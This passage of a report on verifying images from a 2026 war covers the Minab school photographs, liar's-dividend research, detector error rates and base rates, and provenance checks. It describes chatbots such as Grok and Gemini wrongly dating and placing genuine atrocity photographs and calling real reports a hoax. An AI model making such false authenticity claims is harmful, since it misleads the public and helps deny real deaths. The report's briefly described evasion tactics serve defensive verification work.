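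A summary tool given only these two articles might well label reports of a strike on the Qatar radar as disinformation in its summary for a commander. As The Aviationist points out, even partial damage to such a radar can reduce warning coverage and complicate the response to later attacks. A commander who believed the summary would therefore overestimate the defences while more missiles were on their way.

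Sources also disagree about the radar's location. Summers describes the false posts as being about a radar at Al Udeid, and The Aviationist also puts the real radar there, but Ynetnews places it at a separate site to the north. If Ynetnews is right, "Iran destroyed a radar at Al Udeid" is false because it names the wrong place, regardless of the forged picture or whether Iran hit the radar. A tool therefore has to write out the exact claim before it gives a verdict.

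### The graves at Minab

Rejecting a genuine picture is the opposite mistake from accepting a fake one. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* warns that judges might make either mistake in court.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, most of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated.

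Chatbots made things worse. The Guardian reported on 17 March that Google's Gemini had placed the graves in Turkey and that Grok, X's chatbot, had placed them in Jakarta.

All three objections were wrong, and they contradict one another. An AI-generated image would not be a photograph of Turkey or Jakarta, and one photograph cannot be of both. The diaspora accounts disputed that the image was a real photograph, while the chatbots disputed its caption. A tool that reported "three sources question this image" would be treating incompatible errors as agreement.

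The photograph was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot credit the verification to work posted by the journalist Malachy Browne, but do not describe the steps. Anyone filing the photograph as evidence should record those steps along with the result, because a verdict of "verified" or "fake" is hard to examine without them. The check also has to cover the place and date.

Other pictures of the same tragedy were circulating at the time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined a synthetic image of people leaning over body bags, which Zarah Sultana, a member of parliament, had shared as a picture of the children's funeral. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist, found identical portraits on several of the burial shrouds and blurred smears where other faces should have been. The earliest account that Full Fact could find sharing the picture said it had done so "symbolically to reflect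 the scale of the tragedy".

Meanwhile, Grok was telling users that a genuine photograph of the damaged school was an old one. According to the EBU, the chatbot repeated this false claim for hours, linking the photograph to a 2021 attack in Kabul and calling the media reports a hoax. In 2025, Grok had similarly wrongly connected a photograph of a girl in Gaza with Yazidi refugees in 2014, according to AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*.

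An analyst looking at Minab in early March could have had three pictures that people had called fake, although only the funeral picture was. Counting the fake labels would have made the deaths look doubtful, even though the two genuine photographs were good evidence of them and the synthetic one was not evidence either way.

None of the three pictures could show who had fired the missiles, and five days into the war the EBU still described the origin of the attack as unknown. But Hindustan Times' *Investigation* includes a frame from a video that, experts told Reuters, appears to show an American Tomahawk missile hitting near the school. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The review treated the attack as an American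 strike and found that old satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to it.

President Donald Trump had earlier blamed Iran. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the Pentagon had not published the review, even though members of Congress had demanded its findings in July. The case for American responsibility is strong, but in March someone could have accepted the graves photograph as real and still reasonably concluded that the attacker's identity was not established.

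People often call a real image fake because of a detail that looks wrong. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online for food. Bluesky users decided he was AI-generated because the embroidered words on his blanket were garbled. The blanket was real, and manufacturers decorate cheap textiles with this sort of misspelled English. Gibberish can be a useful clue in other images. Chopra reports that nonsensical coordinates helped expose another false satellite image from the Iran war, and real satellite companies have good reason to get their coordinates right. When a flag includes the reason for it, readers can judge whether the clue means anything in that particular image.

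### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend, a term the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced in 2019, is the benefit a guilty party gains by calling genuine evidence fake. In 2017, for instance, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photographs dating back to 2012. Some of the circulating pictures may well have been old, but that did not make the others fake.

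The Minab case fits the definition only loosely. The social media users who called the photograph AI-generated had not bombed the school, and some of them probably believed what they wrote. Decades of official lies had given Iranians abroad good reason to distrust their foreign minister. But whoever bombed the school benefited from the doubt without having to lie about the photograph.

The best evidence that such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, *American Political Science Review*, 2024), which reports five survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Participants read about the scandal, except some in Studies 1 and 4, who watched a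 video.

The researchers then randomly varied the politician's response. In most of the studies, some participants saw no response. Others saw a statement that the story was false and that nobody can tell what is true these days, which the researchers call "informational uncertainty". A third group saw a statement that blamed political opponents and called on supporters to resist them, which the researchers call "oppositional rallying". Participants then answered four questions about whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

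The table gives the change in support compared with no response, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary). Political psychologists regard 0.1 as small and 0.2 as medium.

| The politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

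In the 2021 text group, about 44 per cent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw either denial. That is a large gain from one short, untrue statement. Schiff and colleagues pooled the text results from four studies and found effects of 0.17 for uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

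The denials mostly failed against video, except for the rallying message in November 2022. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with deepfakes by then, or that the elections that month may have made them more partisan. The comparison with text is imperfect because the politician called the video a deepfake but simply denied the written story. It is harder to believe that somebody made a convincing fake video than that a reporter got something wrong.

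It is less clear why the denials worked. Three studies found no significant change in whether people believed the scandal. The last study asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 per cent to about 36 per cent. Some participants may have backed the politician for fighting back without changing their minds about the facts.

The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. In a separate experiment, they reduced it by 0.12 standard deviations compared with an apology, but perhaps only because a politician who apologises confirms that the press was right. In that experiment, calling the story misinformation won more support than apologising, by 0.10, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Liars may therefore have gained much of this benefit from plain denials long before deepfakes existed.

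These results may not apply to war. The experiments did not test still photographs, and the scandals involved offensive remarks rather than the deaths of children. All the participants were Americans, and the last of them answered in 2022, before convincing AI video was easy to make, so the reassuring result for video may be out of date. The accused politicians also made their own denials, so the experiments do not show what happens when a supposedly neutral AI tool calls the evidence fake. People would probably believe the tool more readily than they would believe the accused, so a wrong flag would help a guilty government more than its own denial would.

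Corrections may help. In one of the studies, the gain in support disappeared among participants who saw a fact-check rejecting the politician's denial. But that gain was only 0.08, and the correction came immediately. By contrast, the Minab photograph had already circulated as an alleged fake before it was verified.

### Do examiners doubt too much?

Casu, Guarnera and colleagues (2023), in *GenAI Mirage*, worry that even professional image examiners will fall into this kind of doubt. They propose an "impostor bias", a tendency to doubt images, video and audio because AI could have made them, whatever the item itself looks like. An examiner with this bias would start from suspicion and might throw out authentic evidence.

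The idea is plausible but untested. The paper's abstract presents the bias as real, but the body calls it "a hypothetical bias with no empirical basis yet". The paper includes a small experiment in which 15 students looked at unclear frames from a surveillance camera. Only two of their 165 answers confidently identified a human face, although a technical consultant had claimed to see one. The experiment shows how expectation can shape what an expert sees, but it does not involve suspicion that an image is AI-generated.

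Examiners should become more suspicious as fakes become more common, so doubt alone does not show bias. To show bias, researchers would have to give examiners a mixture of real and fake images and find that they rejected too many of the real ones, given how many were fake.

Research on the general public gives mixed results. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that people tend to accept material as authentic, the opposite of impostor bias. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70 per cent of one group of participants and 89 per cent of another assumed that an image was AI-generated. Despite this stated suspicion, the second group, which judged more sensitive scenes, correctly identified only about 40 per cent of the AI images it saw.

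Neither study establishes whether forensic examiners or intelligence analysts show impostor bias. The hypothesis is reasonable, but there isn't yet enough evidence to base a rule on it.

There is better evidence that irrelevant information sways examiners. Casu and colleagues cite research in which unrelated DNA results influenced how people matched fingerprints. One remedy they describe is for the examiner to study the raw item first and then receive context in a recorded order. With an image tool, the analyst would write down what the picture shows before seeing a red "likely AI" label. This takes a little time but protects the analyst from errors in both directions, whether or not impostor bias turns out to be real.

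### What a flag should name

A useful authenticity flag has to identify which part of the image is affected, what kind of fault it has, and which claims depend on it. IntelCenter similarly recommends asking what changed, where, how confident the examiner is, and whether the change affects the meaning.

A flag may refer to the whole image, a small area of it, the soundtrack, the caption or the credit. The credit is easy to overlook. DW found an account on X that posed as MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyzes satellite images, and posted a picture that appeared to show facilities burning at Ras Laffan in Qatar. The site was real, but somebody had added the smoke. An analyst who knew only that the image was manipulated might still have trusted other pictures from the same account.

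The tool should describe the fault with the narrowest word that fits: synthetic, manipulated, miscaptioned or staged. The analyst's next step depends on which it is. A miscaptioned photograph may be good evidence about another place or date, so its source is worth tracing. A synthetic image is evidence only about the people who made and spread it. The tool should also keep harmless processing separate, because some detectors give the same "synthetic" signal for a real picture enlarged with AI as for a completely invented one.

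Finding the dependent claims is harder, but there is a simple test. Delete the image and see what is left to support each claim. Applied to the *Tehran Times* pictures, this could give a flag like the following:

> Somebody made the "after" picture by using AI to add damage to a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025. The caption misidentifies the site, which is a US naval base in Bahrain. These pictures are not evidence of damage in either country. Separate satellite images show that Iran damaged the radar in Qatar, but no evidence was found that it was completely destroyed.

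A tool can write the last three sentences only if it can search for other evidence and someone has recorded which claims depend on which images. A program that has only the image file should stop after the first sentence and add a note that it has not checked the caption or the claim.

The entry for a genuine image needs the same precision. The entry for the Minab photograph might state that the image shows graves dug in Minab after the strike, but cannot establish the number of dead and contains no evidence of who fired. Otherwise readers may think "verified" also applies to an accusation that nobody has checked.

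Busy people will not read five sentences. Many will look only at a colour or a single word, especially in a crisis, so the wording of the short form matters. "Wrong location" or "damage added" is barely longer than "fake", and neither implies that the attack never happened.

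## What a detector score is worth

A detector usually gives its result as a number, such as 0.9, which a busy reader will probably take for a probability. The score's worth depends on which images the developers trained the detector on and how common fakes are among the images it is checking now.

### How detectors work

Most detectors are neural networks. Developers show the network many images labelled real or fake and adjust it until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Designs differ mainly in the clues they use.

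Some detectors use learned semantic features, which capture what an image contains and how its parts fit together. A common shortcut is to train only a small classifier on the output of a large vision model, such as CLIP or DINOv3, that can already represent almost any picture. These features can pick up an odd layout. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes fake satellite images that were symmetrical about their centre, with tiny buildings laid out in a grid.

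Other detectors measure low-level traces, which are statistical irregularities too faint to see. Many image generators enlarge a picture in steps, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. A camera produces sensor noise instead. A detector can bring out these traces by subtracting a blurred copy of the image, so that only the fine detail remains. It can also apply a Fourier transform, which splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and measure the strength of each.

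Hybrid detectors combine several kinds of clue. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small detector with one branch for pixel patterns and one for frequencies. The frequency branch alone classified 70.6 per cent of images correctly, the pixel branch alone 80.9 per cent, and the two together 88.5 per cent. AIDE, a detector that several of the studies below tested, combines low-level traces with semantic features.

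Localisation models score every pixel to map the altered region of a picture, partly by finding places where the noise does not match the rest. The map is useful when the edit is small. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VendorBench-100* that a single score for a mostly genuine photograph tends towards "real", because the genuine part outweighs the edit.

Checking for a watermark, as fact-checkers did with the *Tehran Times* picture, is a separate test because it looks for a signal that the generator's maker added on purpose.

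### Why 0.9 does not mean 90 per cent

The network gives each image a raw number of any size. A standard formula converts that number to a score between 0 and 1, but this does not make the score a probability. Scores are calibrated only if, for example, about 90 per cent of the images that score 0.9 are fake, and developers have to test for that.

Many detectors would fail the test. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One detector had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from one generator, but only 35 per cent of the fakes scored above 0.5, the usual cut-off for flagging an image. A reader would have been badly misled by taking a score of 0.4 from this detector as mildly reassuring.

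Developers can recalibrate a detector with images they know to be real or AI-generated. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) used this method to reduce the average calibration error to about one percentage point or less. Performance still varied widely by generator, from 0.837 to 0.994 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Scores that are accurate on average can therefore still be wrong for images from the generator a forger used.

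Even perfect calibration holds only for a given mixture of real and fake images. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a set that is half fake. Among images scoring 0.9, fakes then outnumber real images by nine to one. Since the set began with equal numbers, the score itself supplies that factor of nine, which is its likelihood ratio. In general, for a score *s* calibrated on an even mixture:

likelihood ratio = *s* / (1 − *s*)

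When analysts use the same detector on a stream in which only 5 per cent of images are fake, the odds of fakery before the test are 1 to 19. A score of 0.9 multiplies those odds by nine, giving 9 to 19, or a probability of 9/28. An image with that score therefore has only about a 32 per cent chance of being fake, even though the detector is working correctly.

### The Oak Ridge satellite benchmark

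To interpret a flag, an analyst needs to know how often the detector flags fake images and how often it flags real ones. The best recent figures for overhead imagery come from the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset (GDD), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory released in November 2026.

Earlier results made detectors look better than they were. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reported 95.1 per cent accuracy for one kind of network and 87.0 per cent for another, both trained and tested on the same two collections of satellite fakes. The weaker network sometimes mistook real deserts and cloudy ocean for fakes. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) shows that fakes in the older collections often had blurred areas, warped features or even website logos. When the Oak Ridge team trained AIDE on one of these collections,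 it scored 100 per cent on that collection but 48 per cent on GDD, slightly worse than a coin toss.

GDD has 18,410 images: 8,500 real, 7,500 wholly synthetic, and 2,410 in which the researchers altered part of a real picture. The team trained five detectors on the real and wholly synthetic images, then tested them in three ways. One test used generators and sources of real images that the detectors had seen in training. Another used new generators with the same sources, and the hardest used new generators and new sources. The table gives the percentage of real images that each detector passed as real, followed by the percentage of fakes it caught.

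| Detector | All familiar | New generators | New generators and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 55 / 75 | 55 / 72 | 68 / 72 |
| AIDE | 99 / 99 | 98 / 79 | 82 / 79 |
| Co-SPY | 90 / 100 | 89 / 83 | 54 / 83 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 / 99 | 97 / 72 | 93 / 72 |
| SimLBR | 93 / 95 | 92 / 78 | 79 / 78 |

AIDE missed a fifth of the fakes from new generators, which are the usual concern, but it also misjudged real images. Its accuracy on real images fell from 98 to 82 per cent between the two harder tests. Both tests used the same 1,000 fakes, so the drop came entirely from the change in real imagery. AIDE wrongly flagged 100 of 333 real images from the OrbitalNet collection. These came from the same four satellites as much of the training imagery, so training on a satellite's images doesn't guarantee accuracy on others from it. Detectors had particular trouble with cloud, low contrast and landscapes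 without buildings or trees. Increasing the contrast cut AIDE's false alarms on OrbitalNet from 100 to 81, but gave DINOv3-sup four more.

The localisation results were worse. The researchers measured them with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of altered pixels a model finds with the share of its marked pixels that really are altered. TruFor, a model trained on an older set of altered satellite images, scored 0.951 on that set and 0.266 on GDD. The standard version of TruFor, with no training on satellite images, scored 0.620 on GDD, so training on the older set had made the model much worse there. Training on GDD itself raised the score to 0.795.

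The standard version detected crude pasted squares fairly easily. It had the most trouble when someone copied an object from elsewhere in the same picture, or when a generator redrew the whole image to change one part. A forger who wants to add an extra aircraft to a runway might well use one of these methods.

### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule combines a test's error rates with the base rate. Take 10,000 satellite images, of which 5 per cent are fake, and run AIDE on them with its figures for familiar data:

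1. There are 500 fakes and 9,500 real images.
2. AIDE catches 99 per cent of the fakes, which is 495.
3. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real images, which is 95.
4. Of the 590 flagged images, 495 are fake, so a flag means about an 84 per cent chance of fakery.

At its rates for unfamiliar generators and sources, AIDE catches 79 per cent of the 500 fakes, or 395. It also flags 18 per cent of the 9,500 real images, or 1,710. That makes 2,105 flagged images, of which 395 are fake, so a flagged image has about a 19 per cent chance of being fake.

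If half of the 10,000 images are fake, the same figures for unfamiliar images give 3,950 correct flags and 900 false ones, so a flagged image has about an 81 per cent chance of being fake. AIDE also misses 1,050 fakes and passes 4,100 real images, so an unflagged image still has about a 20 per cent chance of being fake.

Likelihood ratios make this calculation quicker. For a flagged image, the ratio is the share of fakes flagged divided by the share of real images flagged. For an unflagged image, it is the share of fakes missed divided by the share of real images passed.

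- Flag, familiar data: 0.99 / 0.01 = 99
- Flag, unfamiliar data: 0.79 / 0.18 = 4.4
- No flag, familiar data: 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.01
- No flag, unfamiliar data: 0.21 / 0.82 = 0.26

The analyst multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it. At a 5 per cent base rate and on unfamiliar data, that is 1/19 × 4.4 = 0.23. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them to a probability, and 0.23 / 1.23 is about 19 per cent, as before.

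| Base rate | Flagged, familiar data | Flagged, unfamiliar data | Not flagged, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 84% | 19% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 96% | 52% | 6% |
| 50% | 99% | 81% | 20% |

False alarms matter most when fakes are rare. DINOv3-sup catches fewer unfamiliar fakes than AIDE, but it flags only 7 per cent of real images, so it is about 10 times as likely to flag a fake as a real image. At a 5 per cent base rate, an image it flags has a 35 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 19 per cent for one flagged by AIDE. Small errors in the false-alarm rate also affect these estimates. AIDE actually flagged nine of 750 familiar real images, or 1.2 per cent, and using that figure lowers the 84 per cent to about 81.

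These calculations cover only wholly synthetic images, because GDD's detection tests included no others. The *Tehran Times* picture began as a real satellite image, so the 79 per cent catch rate does not apply to it.

### The base rate in a crisis

Nobody knows the base rate of fakes when a crisis starts, and it differs between channels. Fakes are presumably rare in a direct feed from a satellite company and common among "before and after" pictures posted by anonymous accounts, so an average over both would be wrong for each.

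An estimate of the base rate from the number of flags depends almost entirely on the detector's false-alarm rate, which the analyst does not know either. Suppose AIDE flags 25 per cent of a new batch. If it flags 18 per cent of real images and 79 per cent of fakes, about 11 per cent of the batch is fake. If it flags only 10 per cent of real images, as it did for one of the unfamiliar sources in GDD, the fake share is 22 per cent. If it flags 30 per cent of real images, as it did on OrbitalNet, even a batch with no fakes would produce more flags than this.

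An adversary can also change the base rate. A government could release hundreds of synthetic pictures in an hour, or send genuine ones through a channel for months before adding a forgery. Last month's base rate may then be worse than none, because it gives false confidence. A more sensible approach is to try a range of base rates, as in the table above, and see whether the decision changes. If the probability that a flagged picture is synthetic lies between 19 and 81 per cent, the analyst has a reason to investigate but no grounds for telling a minister that the picture is fake.

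The adversary also chooses the generator. AIDE missed 48 per cent of GDD's fakes from the generator RSPaint but 3 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. If half the images in a channel are fake and all the fakes come from RSPaint, an unflagged image has about a 37 per cent chance of being fake, rather than 20 per cent.

### Combining detectors

An analyst could run a second detector and, if the two made their errors independently, multiply their likelihood ratios. Flags from both AIDE and DINOv3-sup on unfamiliar data would then have a combined ratio of about 45, which would raise the probability that an item is synthetic from a base rate of 5 per cent to about 70 per cent.

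But detectors trained on the same images tend to fail on the same images. All five detectors in the Oak Ridge study, despite their different designs, missed more fakes from RSPaint than from the other two new generators. AIDE missed 21 per cent of all the unfamiliar fakes and DINOv3-sup missed 28 per cent, so if their errors were independent, about 6 per cent would get past both. Calculating this separately for each generator, using the counts from Arndt and colleagues, gives about 12 per cent overall. That figure assumes the errors are independent within each generator's output, so the true one could be higher.

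Detectors can also make the same errors because they share components. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from different companies' teams that both rely on DINOv3. One combines six copies of it and the other combines two. Using both systems together may still improve accuracy, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, and a tool should not report "two detectors agree" as though it were. The proper way to combine detectors is to run them together on images known to be real or fake, and measure how often both flag the fakes and how often both flag the real images.

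### Compression, screenshots and evasion

Low-level traces are easily lost. Social media platforms and messaging apps shrink and recompress pictures, which removes fine detail. A screenshot redraws the picture at a new size and saves it as a new file. By the time an analyst sees a photograph from a war zone, it may have gone through all of this several times.

To measure how processing affects detection, Gushchin and colleagues applied up to five kinds of processing, drawn from 35, to each image in a set of matched real and synthetic images. On the hardest set, the best detector they had trained for this task had an AUC of 0.752. The best specialised detector without that training had an AUC of 0.550, little better than guessing. Processing generally made conventional detectors miss more fakes and flag more real photographs as fake. Repeated compression reduced detector performance even at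 its mildest setting.

anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*, describe the same problem from the field. They work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that puts fact-checkers in touch with forensic specialists. Some of those specialists declined to give a verdict when the quality was too low. One such case was a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. A tool should be able to decline in the same way, because a score of 0.5 from a ruined file looks like a finding when it is really an absence of one.

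*Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that the same detector can give quite different scores to different copies of a picture, so it helps to find the earliest and sharpest copy before running any test. The paper's method combines the scores but gives less weight to poor copies. Scores from ten reposts still don't count as ten independent tests, because all ten are versions of one image.

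Deliberate evasion is harder to allow for. A forger can run a picture through publicly available detectors and release it only if it passes. The published error rates then no longer apply, because they were measured on fakes that nobody had screened this way. When an image comes from a capable state, the lack of a flag should lower suspicion very little, however well the detector did on benchmarks. Somebody who wants a genuine photograph dismissed could also circulate a degraded copy that detectors tend to flag.

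### Ordinary photographs and video

Detectors for ordinary photographs also do worse on unfamiliar images. Ding and colleagues tested detectors on pictures from 26 recent generators. One detector, AIDE, caught 0.1 per cent of the fakes as released and 88 per cent after retraining on a small part of the new collection, so the problem was evidently outdated training rather than the design. The team's own detector was the most accurate, at 88.5 per cent, but its accuracy fell to between 68 and 70 per cent on two other recent collections. On one of them it flagged nearly half of the real photographs as fake.

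Good training data can improve a detector a great deal. *SSAFE* (2026) reports that a detector trained on only 10,000 images correctly passed 98.3 per cent of modern real photographs and caught 94.2 per cent of images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. When the researchers trained it on a different set of 50,000 images, it caught every GPT-Image-1 image but passed only 29.7 per cent of real photographs. A vendor could truthfully quote only the second version's 100 per cent detection rate, even though that version would be nearly useless because it flags most real photographs as synthetic.

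Deshmukh and colleagues compared commercial services with other detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Of these, 79 were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been 79 per cent accurate. The best service, Neural Defend, caught nearly all the fakes and wrongly flagged three of the 21 real images. Another, Hive, flagged no real images but caught only 30 per cent of the fakes. With so few real images, the false-alarm rates are very rough, so the test is more useful for exposing weaknesses than for predicting performance in the field.

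Detection is less reliable for video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips generated by seven recent video models, showing one person speaking in public, including in official statements. Leading detectors performed close to chance. Human viewers correctly identified 52.6 per cent of the synthetic clips and 76 per cent of the real ones, so a viewer's verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos after simulating the compression that reposting causes. Most of the detectors built on vision-language models, which take both images and text, labelled videos "real" by default and missed most fakes.

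### Vision-language models as forensic judges

Many analysts will find it easier to ask a general-purpose AI model whether a picture is fake than to run a specialised detector. In good conditions this now works well. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the 198 face portraits they had used to test 1,667 people. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, released in July 2026, averaged 92.8 per cent accuracy across real and synthetic portraits, compared with 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 averaged 88.6 per cent.

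A flag from one model is much stronger evidence than a flag from the other, despite their similar averages. Claude-fable-5 caught all 132 synthetic portraits but also called 22.7 per cent of real photographs AI-generated, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.4. Gpt-5.6-sol caught 87 per cent of the fakes and, by the study's figures, flagged just one of 66 real photographs, for a ratio of about 57. If 5 per cent of portraits are fake, one that gpt-5.6-sol flags has roughly a 75 per cent chance of being fake, and one that claude-fable-5 flags has about a 19 per cent chance. But a portrait that claude-fable-5 passes is very likely real. The ratio of 57 is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm, but the contrast between the models is clear.

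A model's bias can reverse between tests. In this study, Claude-opus-4.8 called about two-thirds of real portraits AI-generated, but in VendorBench-100 it flagged no real images and missed most fakes. The two tests used different images and instructions, so an agency would have to test a model on its own material, with the exact instructions its analysts use.

The models were also unstable. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different labelled examples at the start, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. In their written reasons, models cited over-smooth skin both when they correctly spotted a fake and when they wrongly rejected a real photograph, so such a reason mostly restates the verdict. An analyst should treat it as a suggestion of where to look, then check whether the detail is there.

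These results are all for clean portraits from two July 2025 generators. On the more varied pictures in REALIS, open-weight vision-language models, which anyone can download, had a median AUC of 0.625 that fell to 0.538 after processing. The leading commercial models may well do better, but the portrait results alone do not show that they would on a recompressed picture of a burning border post.

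### Using a weak detector to decide what to check first

A detector whose flags are wrong four times out of five is nearly useless for judging whether a particular picture is synthetic. It can still help an agency choose which pictures to check first when there are too many for its staff to check at once.

In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 5 per cent of them fake, AIDE would flag 2,105 images, based on its figures for unfamiliar data. Analysts who checked all the flagged images would find 395 fakes, nearly four times the 105 or so they would find by checking the same number at random. The gain is smaller when fakes are more common. If half the images are fake, checking flagged images finds only about 1.6 times as many fakes as checking at random.

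Some detectors' scores are of little use for ranking images. The released version of AIDE, for example, gave recent synthetic photographs almost the same scores as real ones, so sorting by its score would have been little better than sorting at random. Before relying on a detector's ranking, an agency needs some evidence that the detector ranks the kind of material the agency handles better than chance.

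Three precautions make this use safer. Staff should record unflagged images as "not yet checked", because about 105 of them are fake in the example. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged images. This catches some of the fakes the detector misses and, combined with the results for flagged images, gives a direct estimate of the base rate. They should fully check any picture that could justify retaliation, whatever its score. A genuine photograph of a staged attack would probably score close to zero, so a queue sorted by score alone would put it last.

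## Watermarks, signed records and chain of custody

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what people and programs did to it. It can sometimes establish an image's origin directly, whereas a detector has to infer the origin from the pixels. The record may be signed metadata, an invisible watermark or a satellite company's log.

Provenance is evidence about a file's history, not about the event in the picture. A perfect record for the photograph of the burning border post might establish that a particular phone took it at dawn and that nobody altered it afterwards. It could not establish who set the fire, and it would be equally valid if the phone's owner had set it.

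### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records, called Content Credentials, depend on two cryptographic tools. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check.

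1. The camera or program writes statements about the picture, such as when and how it was made and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash of the image file, leaving out the space reserved for the record itself.
3. It combines this hash with hashes of the statements and signs the result. An attached certificate identifies the company that holds the key.
4. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.
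5. A checker recalculates the hashes, tests the signatures and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

The company that made the device or software, not the photographer, normally signs the record. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives the example result "Info by Google LLC". A valid record means that the named company's product made the statements in it and that the file has not changed since.

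A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a synthetic image on a good screen. The signing system can also fail. In 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates for signed photographs after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image it should not have signed.

A failed check is harder to interpret, because there are several ways to fail.

| Result | What it shows | Possible innocent cause |
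|---|---|---|
| Hash does not match | The file or its record changed after signing | Someone saved it in a program that does not support the standard |
| Signer not recognised | The checker cannot vouch for the signer | The product is not on the trusted list |
| Record unreadable | Almost nothing | An old version of the standard, or a software bug |
| No record | Almost nothing | The camera never made one, or a website removed it |

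Google's checker, for instance, reads only version 2.2 and later of the standard and cannot read records that an app stores separately from the image. A tool should report which check failed, because reporting only "invalid credentials" could make an ordinary compatibility problem look like tampering.

A missing record is informative if the supplier normally provides one. If a news agency signs all its photographs and one arrives unsigned, an analyst should call the agency.

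### Invisible watermarks

Google DeepMind introduced SynthID in August 2023, in Gowal and Kohli's *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*. It marks the pixels of AI-generated images with a pattern that people cannot see but a matching program can detect. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive when a website strips out the metadata. Google says it usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression, though many alterations together may defeat it. Fact-checkers found the pattern in the *Tehran Times* radar picture after it had spread on social media.

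In that case, Summers reported, the tool confirmed that Google's AI had generated "all or part" of the image. A watermark is strong evidence that AI was used on an image, but not that it changed anything important. A photographer who uses Google's editor to remove a passer-by from a genuine war photograph may leave a watermark in it. Someone who wants people to dismiss that photograph could deliberately do the same and circulate the marked copy. Analysts can guard against this by finding the earliest copy and comparing it with the marked one.

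The lack of a watermark is much weaker evidence. According to Google's help page, alterations can hide the watermark, and small edits may not carry a detectable one. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of recolouring a small flower in the background. A single crater in a wide satellite scene might cover as few pixels, but it would change the picture's meaning. The help page therefore goes too far when it also tells users that if the check finds no watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the image. Gemini, Google's chatbot, also detects only content from Google's own tools, although other companies have begun to use SynthID.

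Some arithmetic makes the asymmetry clearer. Let *g* be the share of fakes that come from generators whose watermark the checker can read, and *d* the share of those in which it finds the watermark. The check then catches a share *gd* of all fakes. It almost never finds a watermark in an image that AI has not touched, so:

likelihood ratio for "no watermark found" ≈ 1 − *gd*

Suppose Google's tools made 30 per cent of the fakes in a channel (*g* = 0.3) and the check finds the watermark in 90 per cent of those. A fake is then 0.73 times as likely as a real image to show no watermark (1 − 0.27). If half the images in the channel are fake, one with no watermark still has a 42 per cent chance of being fake. A forger who knows about the watermark will use a different generator, in which case *g* is zero and finding no watermark doesn't change the probability that the image is fake.

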